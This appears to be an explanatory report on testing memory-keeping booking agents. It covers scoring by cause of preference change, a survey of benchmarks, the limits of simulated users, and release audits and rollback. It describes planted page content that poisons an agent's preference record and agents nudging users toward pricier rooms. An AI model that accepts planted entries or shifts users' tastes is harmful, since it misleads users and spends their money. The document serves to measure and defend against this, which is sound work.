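- Questions per task shows how much the agent relies on the user. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) sets a useful precedent. Its simulated user answers questions but never volunteers the answer, and the test reports how often each assistant asks without counting a question as a failure.
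- Distance from the no-agent run shows how far the agent moved the user.

For the last measure, both versions of the user can choose from the same shuffled lists at the end. If the version with the agent picks $280 rooms 38% of the time and the version without it picks them 31% of the time, the distance is 7 percentage points. To check the simulation, the developer can set the user's susceptibility to zero, which should make the distance zero apart from chance.

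Carroll and colleagues use a distance that also covers the choices made along the way:

D = Σ_t E[value of the item chosen at t to the user with the system − its value to the user without it]

With random recommendations as the baseline, the distance D calculated from the reported totals is 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender without a penalty and 0.71 for the one with it. D can miss a change if both versions of the user value the chosen items equally, so the shuffled lists are still necessary.

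### Why the results need a row for each cause

Suppose the test has 100 histories for each cause. The table shows how many of them three imaginary agents get right.

| Agent | Lasting change | Passing need | Page content | Agent influence | Total out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every change permanent | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Never updates | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Usually identifies the cause | 80 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 290 |

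The agent that never learns has the highest total score. The third agent ranks second, although it follows most real preference changes and rejects most false ones.

In Hossain and colleagues' results, an assistant without personalisation scored perfectly on resisting planted content and ignoring false changes, but it followed none of the genuine changes.

If lasting changes counted as much as the other three causes together, the first two agents would score 50% and the third 75%. But that average still wouldn't show which false changes an agent accepts. An agent that wrongly adopted a change in 90 of the page histories, and no other false change, would get the same 70% on false changes as the third agent but would be far easier to attack.

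If the developer wants a single number, a better one is the share of sets in which the agent handles all four histories correctly. The first two agents score zero. The third would get all four right in about 27 of the 100 sets if its errors were independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), and in at most 60 however its errors overlap.

An agent that always asked the user could get all 400 right if the simulated user answered truthfully, so a score is hard to interpret without the number of questions the agent asked. Scores also vary by chance. With 100 histories, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%.

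### Which causes existing benchmarks cover

Benchmarks with changing preferences mostly test whether an agent keeps up with the user. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, in which users add, remove and replace preferences in conversation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) presents MemPABench, which tests agents on preferences about how they should assist their users. On MemPABench, agents that kept their memory in files tracked changes better than those that retrieved stored entries, but they still applied preferences in the wrong contexts.

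Three other projects come closer to testing influence. *ACCORD* (2026) has shopping and travel tasks in which some preferences appear only after the agent shows the user something. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) try to distinguish users who respond to evidence from users whom a model has nudged. RecLoop, from *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), simulates a recommender's feedback loop. A language model plays each user and picks a recommended item, and the recommender then retrains on those choices.

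| Benchmark | Lasting change | Passing need | Page content | Agent influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench, Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Memora, *From Recall to Forgetting* | Yes | No | No | No |
| MemPABench, *Why Bother Me Again?* | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| VitaBench 2.0, Chen and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| PersonaMem-v3, Jiang and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | No |
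| MPBench, Dash and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| D-PREFGUARD, Hossain and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| BeliefShift, Myakala and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| ACCORD, *ACCORD* | No | No | No | Partly |
| RecLoop, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* | No | No | No | Partly |

(AdaptArena is missing because its users' preferences don't change.)

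D-PREFGUARD is the closest benchmark to the proposed test. Its 2,400 episodes include users whose preferences don't change, four patterns of real change, harmless noise and planted content. The main gap is agent influence, which no benchmark in the table covers fully.

In ACCORD, a runner may first learn about carbon-fibre plates, and start to want them, when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. But the scenario contains this preference from the start, so the agent can only uncover it, not create it. The benchmark also rewards the agent for satisfying the preference and doesn't test whether the user would have been better off without it.

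Myakala and colleagues conclude that current models already shift users' beliefs. Their experiment doesn't support this, because the seven models only read finished transcripts and predicted what the user believed, without ever talking to the user. The score for resisting drift is also flawed, because it multiplies the change the model predicts by the user's actual change. If the user hasn't changed, every model gets a perfect score.

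RecLoop lets the system affect what the user sees next, but it simulates a recommender, which doesn't keep notes or make purchases. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests conversational models, all with the same simulated user, who has a hidden adversarial goal and probes each model for failures. This can reveal harmful behaviour in a conversation, but it doesn't compare a user's tastes after months with an agent to their tastes after months without one.

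### Do simulated users change as people do?

A good score on this test is weak evidence about real users if simulated ones behave differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in customer service by having 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

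Most simulated customers made the agent's job easier by volunteering information, staying polite and rarely pushing back. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a small trial, a prompt describing how people behave made some of these features more humanlike but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

In the hotel test, these differences could bias the results in either direction. A talkative user reveals a new preference early, which makes the agent's delay look too short. An agreeable user accepts whatever hotel the agent suggests, which makes the agent's influence look too large and leaves its mistakes uncorrected.

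In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. They also compared simulated users with human participants in four countries, and found that the simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

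These studies cover single conversations, so they don't show how simulated users change over weeks. Some evidence suggests that they change too little. *UXBench Pro* (2026) had language models rate their own state as simulated users on several scales. In 8.2% to 82.0% of longer conversations, depending on the model, all the ratings stayed at their initial values. Even a pushy agent would appear to have no influence on a user like this.

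Simulated users can also change in unintended ways. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), models followed the preferences in their persona but also made different choices on unrelated matters, even when instructed to stay neutral. A simulated user who gets a pay rise might therefore start buying different tea. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on simulated users are really observational studies. If changing the agent also changes the income or education the language model attributes to the user, the two runs no longer test the agent on the same person.

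Storing the preferences in a program prevents both problems, since the language model can no longer change them, but the program's assumptions may still be wrong. For life events, the developer can use Li and colleagues' survey data on how often preferences change. Ratings they counted as changed shifted by an average of 3.64 points on a seven-point scale. There is much less evidence about influence, so the developer should try several levels of susceptibility and check whether the same agent performs best at each level.

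The agent's style can distort the comparison too. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 92.8% of workflows when the assistant restated what it had just tried, but 62.8% when the assistant reported only success or failure. The user had been relying on the assistant's replies as a memory. Giving the user its own log reduced the standard deviation between assistants from 12.4 points to 2.0.

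Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. In a similar study by Hossain and colleagues, forty people used one neutral assistant for two to three weeks, and the researchers replayed the resulting histories to each memory system. Their system's lead over its strongest untrained rival shrank from 5.4 points in simulation to 4.5 with the human histories. This method can test how agents handle lasting changes and passing needs, but it can't measure their influence on users' preferences, because the participants never used the systems under test.

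Measuring an agent's influence requires comparing people who use it with people who don't. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares changes in people's beliefs after talking to an AI with changes after reading flip cards. On health topics, people who talked to a model that had not been told to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their belief than those who read the cards. Having a language model judge the transcripts would be cheaper, but *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found that prompts from existing manipulation detectors did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

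### Checks after release

An agent that does well in simulation and in the smaller human check is ready for a limited release. The developer can then gradually increase the number of users and what the agent may do with its record. For the first 1% of users, the agent could write entries without using them, and the developer could compare the entries with the users' later bookings. At the next stage it could use the entries for suggestions, and only after that for purchases. Each stage has to last long enough for errors to appear. A planted entry may cause errors within a week, but an expired preference shows up only when the user books their next holiday.

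Throughout the release, one random group of users should get the agent without personalised suggestions, and another should not have access to the agent yet. The group sizes can be calculated as they are for randomised trials. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that commercial recommender systems already log interactions and run A/B tests, so many of the tools needed for this exist.

The developer should also audit a random sample of record entries, with the users' permission. An auditor checks each entry against its source and asks the user whether it is still true. If a sample of 300 contains no planted entries, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries are planted.

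Some wrong entries matter more than others. Hossain and colleagues' system tests an entry's influence by removing it and generating the response again. If the response gets no worse, the entry had little influence on it. For bookings, this test would show whether "prefers upmarket hotels" affected which rooms the agent chose. Each test requires an extra run of the model, so an auditor might reserve it for purchases and for entries inferred from behaviour.

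Finally, the developer should decide before launch what will trigger a rollback. One trigger could adapt the influence budget proposed by Kanwal and Tran, who suggest comparing choices in a fixed situation when preferences can't be observed directly. For example, the developer might withdraw the new version if its users pick expensive rooms from a shuffled list at least 3 percentage points more often than the group still waiting for the agent. Other triggers could be a planted entry that leads to a purchase, or a sharp rise in the number of entries users delete.

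Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but the developer will then need more data to detect a real problem.

Restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't remove the entries that the faulty version wrote. Each entry should therefore record which version wrote it and whether the user stated the preference or the agent inferred it. The developer can then withdraw the faulty version's inferred entries and keep what users said themselves. Some of the withdrawn entries will have been correct, and the agent can ask about those when the user next books a room.
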